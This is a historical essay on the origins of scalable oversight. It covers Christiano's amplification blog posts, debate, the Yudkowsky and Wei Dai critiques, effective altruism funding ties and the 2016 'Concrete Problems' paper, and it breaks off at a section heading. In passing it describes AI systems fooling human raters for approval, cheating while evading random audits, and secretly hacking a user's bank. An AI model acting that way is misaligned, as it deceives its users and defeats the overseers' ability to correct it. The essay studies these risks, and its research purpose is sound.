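# The origins of scalable oversight in blog writing, complexity theory and OpenAI research

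## What scalable oversight is, who developed it, and how its origins can be judged

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too expensive or too difficult for people to judge directly each time. Hiring an expert poses a similar problem. A homeowner who wants to remove a wall can pay a structural engineer to say whether the ceiling will stay up. The homeowner can tell whether the report is on time and reads well, but cannot check the load calculation, and a mistake in it may take years to show. If the homeowner pays a bonus for each convincing report, engineers earn more by being convincing, even if their calculations are wrong.

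The homeowner could make the engineer break the calculation into steps small enough for a layperson to follow, or pay a rival engineer to look for mistakes. Researchers have proposed rough counterparts of both for AI overseers, the people or processes whose judgments of an AI system's outputs are used to train it. In amplification, a weak overseer splits a question into parts and passes them to copies of an AI assistant. In debate, two AI systems argue for answers and a weaker judge picks the winner.

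Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both proposals in 2018, two years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* named the problem. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist and a co-author of all three papers, had by then been writing about related ideas on his blogs for years. Many of his readers belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and that has been a major source of money and people for AI safety. This raises the question of whether academic theory changed the ideas of writers close to EA or simply put them in academic form.

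### Training by reward and by human judgement

Engineers train many AI systems by reward. The system tries something, a program computes a number that measures the result, and training makes actions with high numbers more frequent. A game has its own score, but a summary or a piece of legal advice doesn't, so developers use human judgement instead. People compare outputs and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their marks, and the predictions serve as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) credits Christiano with foundational work on it.

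The time that judging takes is the more obvious half of the difficulty. If a training run needs judgements on a million outputs and each takes a minute, the total is about 16,700 hours, or eight years of one person's full-time work. If each takes a day, as a careful check of a scientific argument might, the total is some four thousand working years. A model that predicts the judges' marks reduces the time needed because it generalises from a smaller sample, but it learns only from what the judges could see.

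The other half of the problem remains even with unlimited money. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of research on whether AI could cause human extinction, describes an assistant that improves steadily under human feedback until it is capable enough to win higher approval scores by fooling the people who give them. Christiano illustrates the overseer's position with a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it. Refusing every such proposal would mean giving up a large share of what the AI could have done.

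### Effective altruism, the rationalist forums and their funders

In *On my relation to effective altruism*, Dahlgren quotes the movement's introduction, which defines effective altruism (EA) as "both a research field" that looks for the world's most pressing problems and "a practical community" that acts on the findings. A person can use EA's reasoning without joining the community, and can also take the community's money without using that reasoning.

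The movement overlaps with a set of online forums, the best known being LessWrong, whose members call themselves rationalists and write about how to reason well. Burden traces the early discussion of AI risk through these circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of such systems, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Much of that decade's thinking took place in online communities and small research centres, and it treated an advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises some goal. According to Burden, the writers of the time mostly stressed how hard it is to specify the right goal and to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. Scalable oversight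 addresses a different question, which is how a person might check the agent's work, answer by answer, during training. So even if everything came from the forums, Christiano's proposals did not simply repeat what the forums had been discussing.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder near the EA movement, was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has directed more than $4 billion to causes that include global health, animal rights, AI safety and the EA community.

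The funder, Open Philanthropy, did not adopt the forums' research as its own. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 for MIRI "despite strong reservations about their research agenda", and kept the grant small because it doubted the value of MIRI's approach relative to other directions. It raised the sum to $3.75 million over three years when it renewed the grant, which was still much less than it offered a laboratory that built AI systems.

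In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the reasoning in unusual detail. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal of general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other board member. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research (research on making AI systems try to do what people want of them) where he saw promising work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The benefits it listed included more legitimacy for safety work outside OpenAI and better career options for leading researchers who wanted to do it.

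The page ends with a disclosure that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The grant came after the 2016 paper, so it cannot have paid for that work, and it funded OpenAI in general rather than any particular idea. It did put the head of a funder close to EA on OpenAI's board, at a time when two authors of the later amplification and debate papers were advising him. OpenAI researchers published those papers a year later. This is good evidence about who encouraged the work, but weak evidence about where its content came from.

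### Paul Christiano

People who talk about "EA researchers" often conflate those who belong to the effective altruism movement, those who have taken its money and those whose work its members like to read. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who worked on debate at OpenAI, is a documented member. She writes in *About Me* that she has been involved in effective altruism since around 2010 and belongs to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity.

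Christiano is a more complicated case. Pablo interviewed him for an EA readership in *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization* while Christiano was still a graduate student, and introduced him as a research associate at MIRI and a research advisor at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Christiano talked about the movement as a sceptical insider. He thought it was more important for the movement to get "our act together" than to grow quickly, and he called some of its leaders' estimates of the returns to recruitment (over 30 percent a year) an epistemic error. Asked where to give, he named Good Ventures and GiveWell Labs as the most credible effort in the field. Their partnership became Open Philanthropy, which he later advised.

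Christiano's later ties also point to effective altruism (EA). The EA Forum's 2022 entry *Paul Christiano* lists him as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, a board member at Ought (which ran experiments on human reasoning) and a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. His own account of why he works on AI reasons in several steps from a utilitarian concern for the very large populations of the future to writing machine learning code. This is clearly EA reasoning, and it explains his choice of problem, but it does not settle where he found his methods.

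Other people have applied the label more freely. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited anonymous sources in reporting that employees of the US standards agency feared his "association with EA and longtermism" (longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today). He got the post anyway, and NIST's *Paul Christiano* describes him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Ngo's (2020) *EA reading list*, compiled for readers of the movement's forum, includes posts from Christiano's blogs, one of which is titled Rational Altruist, but this is evidence only that he had an audience there.

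Christiano's academic record is just as extensive. He earned a degree in mathematics at MIT and a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 2017 under Umesh Vazirani. In *Publications*, he lists a paper on network flows that won the best paper award at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in 2011; a paper with Scott Aaronson on quantum money in 2012; and best student paper awards in 2014 and 2016. In 2018, the year of the amplification and debate papers, he co-authored a paper on certifying the randomness that a single quantum device produces.

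Christiano's dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017), addresses a problem close to scalable oversight but distinct from it. It asks how an algorithm can learn from feedback when some of the people who give it are lying. For example, if a marketplace recommends merchants based on reviews, a merchant who buys false reviews rises in the rankings, and the algorithm meets its formal objective while honest customers lose out.

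In the model, an unknown set $H$ of users is honest. In each round the learner makes a decision for one user, who then reports a loss. The total loss over the rounds that involve users in $H$ is $\ell(H)$, and $\mathrm{OPT}(H)$ is the loss those users would have had if they had all followed the single best strategy in hindsight. Christiano proved upper bounds on the regret, $\ell(H)-\mathrm{OPT}(H)$. In the simplest setting, manipulation adds roughly $\sqrt{k\alpha}$ of regret per user, where $k$ is the number of decisions each user faces and $\alpha$ is the fraction of users who manipulate. The added regret per decision is therefore about $\sqrt{\alpha/k}$, which shrinks as each user faces more decisions. With one manipulator in ten users, and constants ignored, it falls from 0.1 at ten decisions per user to 0.01 at a thousand.

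By 2017 Christiano had spent years on guarantees that hold even when the feedback behind an objective is bad. In his dissertation, though, the bad feedback comes only from dishonest users, since honest users know what each recommendation was worth to them. No theorem in it covers the problem in scalable oversight, where an honest overseer cannot tell how good the work is. The dissertation also belongs to learning theory, which is how Filan (2021) describes Christiano's doctorate when introducing him on a podcast, and not to the theory of proofs and their checking.

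Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He wrote in 2021, in Christiano, in *AMA*, that he left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. In September 2026 he came back in another role: the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's. (Axios has him joining both boards outright.)

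### Amodei, Irving and Steinhardt

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote the 2016 paper and the amplification and debate papers. He advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its director. These are close ties to a funder, but they do not show that he belonged to the movement or agreed with it.

Geoffrey Irving is the first author of the debate paper. Christiano notes beside his list of publications that theory conferences order names alphabetically, whereas machine learning papers tend to put the largest contributor first and the manager last. By the machine learning convention, the debate paper was chiefly Irving's and the amplification paper chiefly Christiano's, with Amodei as the senior figure on both. Christiano adds that the OpenAI papers of the time presented the work of the whole team, so the order is a hint at best. Irving also led the alignment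 team before Christiano, who has said he would have left OpenAI sooner if Irving's departure had not left him in charge of it.

Jacob Steinhardt co-authored the 2016 paper but neither of the 2018 papers. He and Irving have both published with Christiano, but that is a professional tie, and calling either man an effective altruist because of it would be guesswork. If the debate proposal was mainly Irving's, Christiano's biography cannot by itself explain where debate came from.

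### The adoption account and the theory account

According to the adoption account, the ideas were complete on blogs and the papers gave them academic form. A fair amount of evidence supports this. The blog posts came first. Burden's history describes a similar path, from speculation through online communities to "a rigorous, academic discipline". The funder wanted its concerns to gain standing among mainstream AI researchers. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for funding proposals, Christiano listed amplification and "informed oversight" (how to train an AI to supply information that helps an overseer evaluate it) among the directions that interested him. He expected the money to go either to topics outside the usual research paradigms of machine learning or to people with unusual backgrounds, so he apparently did not think universities were already doing this work.

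According to the theory account, academic theory changed the content of the ideas, not only their presentation. Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. Its version of the homeowner and the engineer is a limited verifier who must check a claim made by a powerful prover. Results about provers and verifiers can show which claims a weak judge could check in principle, and under what rules. If such results gave debate or amplification a mechanism, a reason to expect success, or a known limit, the papers contained something the blog posts did not.

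Christiano's preference for theory lends this some support. In a 2019 interview, whose transcript is hosted on Hugging Face, he said that the solution that most appealed to him "as a theorist" was a method people understand on paper before anyone has built a really powerful system. Two years later he gave about even odds of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as though it should align powerful systems, and thought most of his colleagues were far less hopeful. But this preference is weak evidence, because a researcher can think like a theorist without using any particular theorem.

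The 2019 interview is a problem for both accounts. A year after the OpenAI papers, Christiano said that alignment research was "nowhere close" to a normal academic field, because people in it disagreed more and lacked a mature method that everyone expected to yield progress. If he was right, the papers had done little to give the ideas an academic form, and academic theory had not yet provided a shared way to test them.

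Both accounts may also be true, because Christiano worked in both traditions. He wrote blog posts for EA and rationalist readers during the same years in which he proved theorems at Berkeley, so a post of his could contain complexity theory. The call for proposals also combines the two. It is about existential risk, and one of its questions is whether anyone can design an aligned AI with the help of "exotic resources like a hypercomputer", an imaginary machine more powerful than any real one. Theorists often assume an impossible resource, see whether it lets them solve the problem, and only then ask what a real machine can do. Where the traditions overlap like this, publication dates can't show whether an idea came from EA or academia, and one has to look at the steps of the argument.

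### Four questions for each document

The evidence will differ from case to case, but the same questions apply to all of them:

1. What is the earliest text?
2. Whom does it credit?
3. Which academic result does it use?
4. What would be different without that result?

The earliest text about an idea shows that the idea existed by then, but the idea may be older. Christiano, Amodei and Karnofsky shared a house, so they could have settled a good deal in conversations that left no record.

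Credit is more informative, and both the footnotes of the 2016 paper and the acknowledgements of the debate paper give some. But authors usually thank colleagues who read a draft or suggested an example and rarely mention the courses they took as students, so acknowledgements tend to overstate the influence of colleagues relative to that of training.

A paper uses a result if some step of its argument would fail without that result. Citation alone is not enough, because a paper can cite a theorem as related work or as an analogy and argue for its proposal entirely on other grounds.

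The counterfactual question remains, and Christiano's dissertation shows how to answer it. One natural way to protect honest users is to make a copy of every decision strategy for every possible set of honest users and let the copies compete. This works statistically, because regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of competitors, but it takes far too much computation, because a hundred users already give $2^{100}$ possible sets, about $10^{30}$. Christiano avoided this problem with semidefinite programming, long used to design approximation algorithms, which replaces the collection of sets with a single matrix that a computer can handle. No machine could run his method without that technique, but every theorem would still hold without the marketplace and its dishonest merchants.

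## Paul Christiano's blog posts on amplification, 2012 to 2016

Christiano worked out the idea of amplification in six blog posts. He published the first in April 2012, the second in late 2014 and the other four in January, February, May and October 2016. By Filan's chronology, all six precede his work at OpenAI. Only the October 2016 post is later than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out that June. Christiano reposted several of the six on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, in 2018 and 2019, so anyone who goes by the forum dates would wrongly place them after OpenAI's papers on amplification and debate.

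### Indirect normativity, 2012

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) is about what goal to give an AI and includes no training procedure. Because the right goal is difficult to specify, Bostrom proposed describing how to find out what is good and having the AI do so, which he called indirect normativity. Christiano credited the concept to Bostrom in his first sentence and tried to make it mathematically precise. He did not think the result solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not lead to obviously terrible consequences.

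The definition uses $H$, a mathematical description of a particular person's brain, and $T$, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. The simulated person would sit at this computer, think for as long as they like, and then output a number, $U$. The AI's goal is to make $U$ as large as possible. Its behaviour can affect $U$ because the simulated person can use $T$ to simulate the real world, including the AI, and score the AI on what it does.

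No real computer could run this computation, but the AI only has to reason about what the answer would be. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares this to reasoning about the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. That number is exactly defined, and although nobody can compute it, it is easy to prove that it is larger than a million. Christiano argued that, in the same way, an AI that could not calculate $U$ could still be confident that torturing people would make $U$ low.

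Christiano announced the essay on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*, noting that he had written most of it while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote it because he thought people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time, even someone imaginary.

One commenter found a gap in the argument about torture. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a short fingerprint that is infeasible to reverse in practice, $T$ could still recover the scan by trying every possibility, so $U$ would still be well defined. But an AI with an ordinary computer could learn nothing about the person from the hash, so the definition alone would give it no reason to think that torture scores badly. Christiano replied that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, for instance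 by asking them. The commenter was not satisfied, because nobody knew how to express "torture" formally in the question.

Other objections were about the person, who might drift from their original values over centuries alone with an all-powerful computer, or simply amuse themselves. The 2023 essay adds that every simplification in the brain model is implicitly a moral decision. A model that leaves out hunger, for example, may also leave out some of what makes people care about the hungry.

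Nobody supervises the AI's work during training in this scheme, since the overseer exists only inside a definition. Christiano did anticipate his later posts in one detail in the comments, where he expected the simulated person to begin by creating companions, perhaps copies of themselves, and to work on the problem with them. He took the same attitude to the theory of rational choice in *Indirect decision theory*, where he was not convinced that researchers had to work it out themselves when they might delegate it to an AI.

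### Approval-directed agents, 2014

By late 2014 Christiano had replaced the centuries of reflection with something closer to ordinary supervision. He imagined an agent, Arthur, and a person, Hugh, whom he called the overseer. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh can judge one action at a time, whereas the 2012 definition required judging "the entire future of the universe".

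The obvious drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so a weak overseer limits a strong agent. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an early copy of the post, gives Christiano's reasons for thinking this tolerable. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than the real one could. Hugh can also judge small steps. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh can rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, and billions of sensible small choices could add up to better chess than Hugh plays. Hugh can also have help. Arthur could advise him on his ratings, or directly oversee a more powerful successor.

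That last suggestion already contains the idea of one AI system helping to supervise the next. But it is one item in a list, and Christiano did not explain there how the help would work or why it would be trustworthy.

Arthur's choices depend heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Christiano proposed that Hugh's ratings reflect how bad the outcomes are. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0 and staying put gets 0.995, Arthur stays put.

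Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail mildly. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything carelessly, Arthur would be half-hearted, whereas an agent given a slightly wrong goal could work against its users and hide its mistakes. In a later post on Arbital, he used the term "act-based" for approval-directed agents and for systems that imitate their users or learn their short-term preferences. He argued that an agent needs very little understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

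Well before Christiano wrote any paper on approval direction, academic and industrial research in machine learning changed his mind about how an approval-directed agent could be trained. In the original post he doubted that anyone could get one by searching blindly over possible agents and keeping those that score well, because the designer would have no control over what the agent was pursuing inside. He later added notes saying that he no longer agreed. He now thought that approval direction could probably work with systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, and he made this his main line of work.

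### HCH and ALBA, early 2016

Approval direction still depended on an imaginary Hugh who thinks for a very long time, and long isolation might change what he cares about. In January 2016 Christiano described a way to get a lot of thinking without making any one person think for long. Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers each of his questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

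The definition refers to itself, as a recursive computer program does, and yields an answer only if the copies at some depth stop asking questions. It also requires an enormous amount of work. If each copy asks ten questions and the tree is five levels deep below the first Hugh, the answer takes the work of 111,111 people. Nobody can therefore run HCH on a serious question, but it is useful as an ideal for considering what a person with unlimited, well-organised help could work out.

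In February 2016, Christiano published ALBA, a proposal for getting something like HCH from real training. People train a weak agent directly. A person then works with many copies of that agent to supervise the training of a somewhat stronger agent, and the process repeats with copies of the stronger agent. HCH's tree of people grows impossibly large, whereas ALBA trains a model to do the work of each layer before anyone builds the next.

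### How the loop adds eight numbers

A small sum illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a person who can add two numbers but no more needs the total of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. Four copies of the person add neighbouring numbers and get 4, 5, 14 and 8. Two more copies add those results in pairs and get 9 and 22. A last copy adds 9 and 22 and gets 31. The copies make seven additions in three layers, and each copy does only what the person could already do.

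The amplify-and-distil loop gets the same result with one person and a model that improves in each round:

1. The person adds many pairs of numbers. A model trains on the answers until it can add any pair by itself.
2. The person receives four numbers, gives a pair to each of two copies of the model, and adds the two results. A new model trains on many such answers and learns to sum four numbers in one step.
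3. The person receives eight numbers, gives four to each of two copies of the new model, and adds the two results. A third model trains on these answers and learns to sum eight.

In each round, amplification is the team's work, and distillation is training one fast model to reproduce the team's answers. The person does one addition per training example in every round, however long the list has become. Summing 1,024 numbers without distillation would take 1,023 additions in ten layers, but after ten rounds of amplification and distillation, the model can sum them in one step.

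The example also shows how errors can accumulate in the loop. If each addition has a 1 percent chance of error, the sum of eight numbers is right about 93 percent of the time. For 1,024 numbers, the chance is about one in 29,000. Christiano proposed reliability amplification in response, which combines several copies that are usually right into a group that is right more often. If each of three copies is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time, as long as the copies err independently. Copies of a single model may well make the same mistake together, in which case voting helps little.

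Copying answers in this way is only part of the method, though readers often mistake it for the whole. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, imitation mainly gets the new agent started. Most of the assurance that it will behave well comes from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified team helps to set the reward and asks the new agent to explain its actions. The team can check the new agent because distillation loses some ability, leaving the agent stronger than the one before it but weaker than the team that trains it.

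Thorough checks take too much work to make every time, so the team would make them at random and punish subversion severely. If an agent gains 1 unit of reward from undetected cheating and the team audits 1 percent of its actions, cheating lowers its expected reward once the penalty exceeds 99 units. This calculation assumes that an audit always finds the cheating. If the team can never recognize the cheating, even a very large penalty won't deter it.

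### Reward engineering, May 2016

In May 2016 Christiano posed the reward engineering problem, a name he took from Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher. If an overseer is smarter than the agent in training and makes good decisions, what reward should it give so that the agent's best strategy is to behave well too? The overseer can score the agent's actions directly, reward the agent for acting as the overseer would, or reward it for serving values inferred from the overseer's behaviour. Any of these may take too many resources to apply to every action, so Christiano relied on a companion idea, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time.

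An overseer may be smarter than an agent and still not know what the agent did. A distinguished critic may fail to notice that a mediocre student copied a story from an obscure magazine, although the student knows. Christiano called this the problem of informed oversight. He suggested giving the overseer access to the agent's internal workings, for example by letting the agent share part of its network with a second model that explains the agent's decisions. The 2014 post had taken an overseer's judgement as the standard, but by 2016 he was treating the quality of that judgement as something researchers had to engineer.

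### Capability amplification, October 2016

ALBA needed a procedure for making a team better than its members, and on 2 October 2016 Christiano posed this as a separate problem. A policy is any rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. Given a policy $A$, the task is to use it, along with a person and any other tools, to carry out a strictly better policy $A^+$, meaning one whose behaviour would satisfy people more. $A^+$ may be vastly slower than $A$.

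He illustrated it with a question-answering system that cannot tell whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds asks the system how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water and how much sugar does. It can answer these questions (360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar), and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. In more elaborate versions, assistants create other assistants, pass one another pointers to large structures of information, and share an external memory where they can run programs.

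Christiano then asked how far repeated amplification could go. A policy $C$ is reachable from $A$ if $A^+$ is at least as good as $C$, or if $C$ is reachable from some other policy that is itself reachable from $A$. The ideal starting point is a policy that does nothing at all. An obstruction is a division of all policies into a lower and an upper group such that no policy in the lower group can be amplified until it is as good as even one policy in the upper group. He wanted researchers to find an amplification method and a matching obstruction, which would establish exactly how far the method can go.

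In one of Christiano's obstructions to amplification, a person's brain contains a random yes-or-no function on strings of bits, and the only way to learn its value on a string is to read the person the string, one bit per second, and hear the answer. If each amplification lasts $N$ seconds, nobody can read the person a string longer than $N$ bits. The team therefore can't use the function on longer strings, and an agent trained on the team's answers learns nothing about its values on those strings. The next round has the same person and the same time limit, so no number of rounds produces a policy that knows those values.

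Christiano worried more about a less artificial case, in which a large team of copies of one person must write a good textbook on general relativity. The person has never learned calculus, and each copy works for only a single day. No copy can understand the theory in that time, so the understanding would have to be spread across the whole team, which must still produce individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. "This sounds like a hard problem", he wrote. Adding eight numbers avoids the difficulty because no copy needs a concept it lacks.

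Christiano thought capability amplification was less tractable than his other research problems and unlikely to suit machine learning researchers, so he recommended it to people "with a philosophical focus". Two years later, he and his colleagues at OpenAI published experiments on it with neural networks. He also suggested studying how non-experts can quickly evaluate experts' arguments, a related problem that he expected to be easier. He reasoned that people who can evaluate arguments can much more easily construct them together, and so suspected that judging an answer and finding one were closer in difficulty than they seem.

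### Credits and complexity theory

Christiano credited few people in these posts. He credited Bostrom with the concept of indirect normativity in 2012 and cited it again in 2014. He credited Yudkowsky with the term "act-based" and with suggesting a recursive acronym, which became HCH, and he credited Dewey with "reward engineering". In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The institute's 2015 grant programme also supported the post on capability amplification.

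Christiano's posts on approval and on capability amplification do not mention any complexity class, and neither the 2012 definition nor HCH depends on one. The posts do not connect a tree of questions to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, or to proofs that a weak verifier can check.

The posts nevertheless reason in the style of theoretical computer science. Christiano treated the person as a subroutine that a program can call, and showed that repeated amplification, under mild assumptions, converges to a fixed policy very similar to HCH. The function inside the person's brain is what theorists call an oracle, an imaginary box that immediately answers one kind of question. The demand for a matching method and obstruction follows standard practice in the study of algorithms, where researchers look for the best procedure and for a proof that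 no procedure can do better.

These habits supplied the obstructions and the exact definition of the problem, but not the loop itself. The example of summing eight numbers shows that a reader can understand the loop, and could have invented it, without these habits. For amplification, the dates support the adoption account, because the full loop was on a blog by 2016, along with a good deal of thinking about its limits. The posts contained no theorem about which questions the loop could answer, and no experiment.

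### Yudkowsky's objection

On 16 March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of the approach, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the approach. His central point was that a system built from aligned parts is not necessarily aligned.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules so well that the room answers questions in Chinese, an ability the man himself lacks. Yudkowsky argued that, in the same way, good people could operate the parts of a computer by hand, moving symbols according to rules, and their goodness would not affect what the program does, because none of them knows what it is for. Christiano had described to him an organisation of people who each live for one day and route questions to one another, with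 nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Yudkowsky illustrated the worry with agents who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, after which they stop. He asked how a system of such agents would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus. If they did it by blindly running some larger algorithm, their good intentions would not carry over to that algorithm. The case closely resembles Christiano's example of a textbook on relativity, published eighteen months earlier. Christiano had asked whether the team could do the task at all, while Yudkowsky asked who would be in control if it did.

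Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, systems become misaligned because something inside them is optimising for the wrong thing. His plan was to build weak agents that do no such optimising, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that kind of optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could together carry out an unaligned optimisation, and that this would put him "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, and he proposed to settle it by experimenting on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results.

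Yudkowsky also questioned the analogy with AlphaGo, the Go program that improves by searching ahead from its current judgement and then learning from the results. The rules of Go determine who won, so an outside standard corrects the program at every stage. A person consulting copies of themselves has no such standard and can only converge on whatever they would eventually conclude. Christiano conceded that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people, even with only a little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

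Yudkowsky liked the imitation part of the scheme best. Someone who rewards a program for solving a Rubik's cube can verify that it solves the cube, but not easily that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. An exact imitation of a decent person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that plays Go indistinguishably from a particular master is harder to build than one that beats him. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to imitate people that well would already be dangerous, and looser imitation would not guarantee that the AI had only the person's properties.

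Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He would rely on informed oversight to catch hidden side effects, and on other methods to find situations where an agent is likely to behave badly. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

Yudkowsky's counterexamples refute the general claim that good parts make a good whole, as Christiano accepted, but not the narrower claim that a carefully built organisation can add ability without adding harmful optimisation. The narrower claim was hard to test in 2018 because nobody had stated precisely what counts as harmful optimisation, and the FAQ lists whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question.

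### Wei Dai and the user's control

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who commented regularly on Christiano's posts, criticized Christiano's hope that corrigibility would make up for imperfect alignment. A corrigible agent, roughly, tries to help the user and keep the user in control, and asks when it is unsure. Christiano believed such an agent would want to become more corrigible, so small errors would shrink from one round to the next.

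Dai doubted that an amplified system would stay corrigible when it split its work into small tasks. A good translator knows far more than they can put into words, and can use that knowledge only when they see whole sentences in context. If an amplified system splits a translation into tiny tasks, none of the people involved sees enough to use it. Christiano accepted this loss of ability in translation, but Dai worried that a person's sense of what it means to be helpful would be lost in the same way. To keep a user in control, an agent has to understand what the user meant and weigh the request against what the user would object to, and people do this largely by intuition. An overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally without noticing. The loss resembles Christiano's own obstruction, in which a person has knowledge that short inputs can never draw out.

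One possible solution was to let the system learn about helpfulness from outside sources, such as books or conversations with people. Dai thought this would leave the problem unsolved, because large inputs might corrupt the people the system was learning from, and small ones would leave out what it needed to know.

He gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and undetectably hacks into the user's bank, not realising that the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. The agent would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew the user would stop it. He thought agents could reliably avoid such deliberate evasion even while making ordinary mistakes. Dai later noted that he and Christiano had been using "corrigible" in slightly different senses.

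Their exchange also showed how much the wording of a single sub-question can matter. Christiano had warned that a system might work out what the user values and then ask which behaviour is best according to those values. A system that asks this may optimise for its own estimate of the user's values, and a user who tried to correct the estimate would become an obstacle. He suggested asking instead what the system should do, given that this is its best guess about the user's values. A system that treats its estimate as a guess still has a reason to check with the user. When pressed on how an overseer should handle such questions in general, Christiano said he did not know exactly what it should do to be corrigible.

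## The 2016 paper that named the problem

By June 2016 Christiano had published the first five of his six posts on amplification. That month he and five other researchers named the wider problem "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They listed it third among five research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge from badly designed AI systems.

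Three of the authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Christiano was one at Berkeley. Amodei and Olah, who contributed equally, are listed first. OpenAI wrote in a short announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), that Google Brain researchers had led the work.

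### How the paper came about

In an August interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei explained why he wrote the paper. He had built speech recognisers that were almost as good as people on clear recordings of Americans without strong accents but did terribly on accented or noisy speech. He found a fair amount of research on such failures, but it was scattered across largely unrelated fields, and much of it was older than the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning and wrote about machines smarter than people. He found them thought-provoking but wanted to study systems that existed or soon would. He wrote the paper to fill the gap between their work and the research on failures.

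According to Open Philanthropy, Amodei and Steinhardt went with Holden Karnofsky to a 2013 meeting with MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, about MIRI's strategy. The funder describes both men as its science advisors. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) called four of the six authors "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy, including Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano. He recommended the paper as a guide to the kind of research he would be most excited to fund. He did not claim to have commissioned it, and Amodei did not mention the funder when he described how the project began. The authors thanked Google Brain for encouraging them to publish.

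### Too expensive to evaluate often

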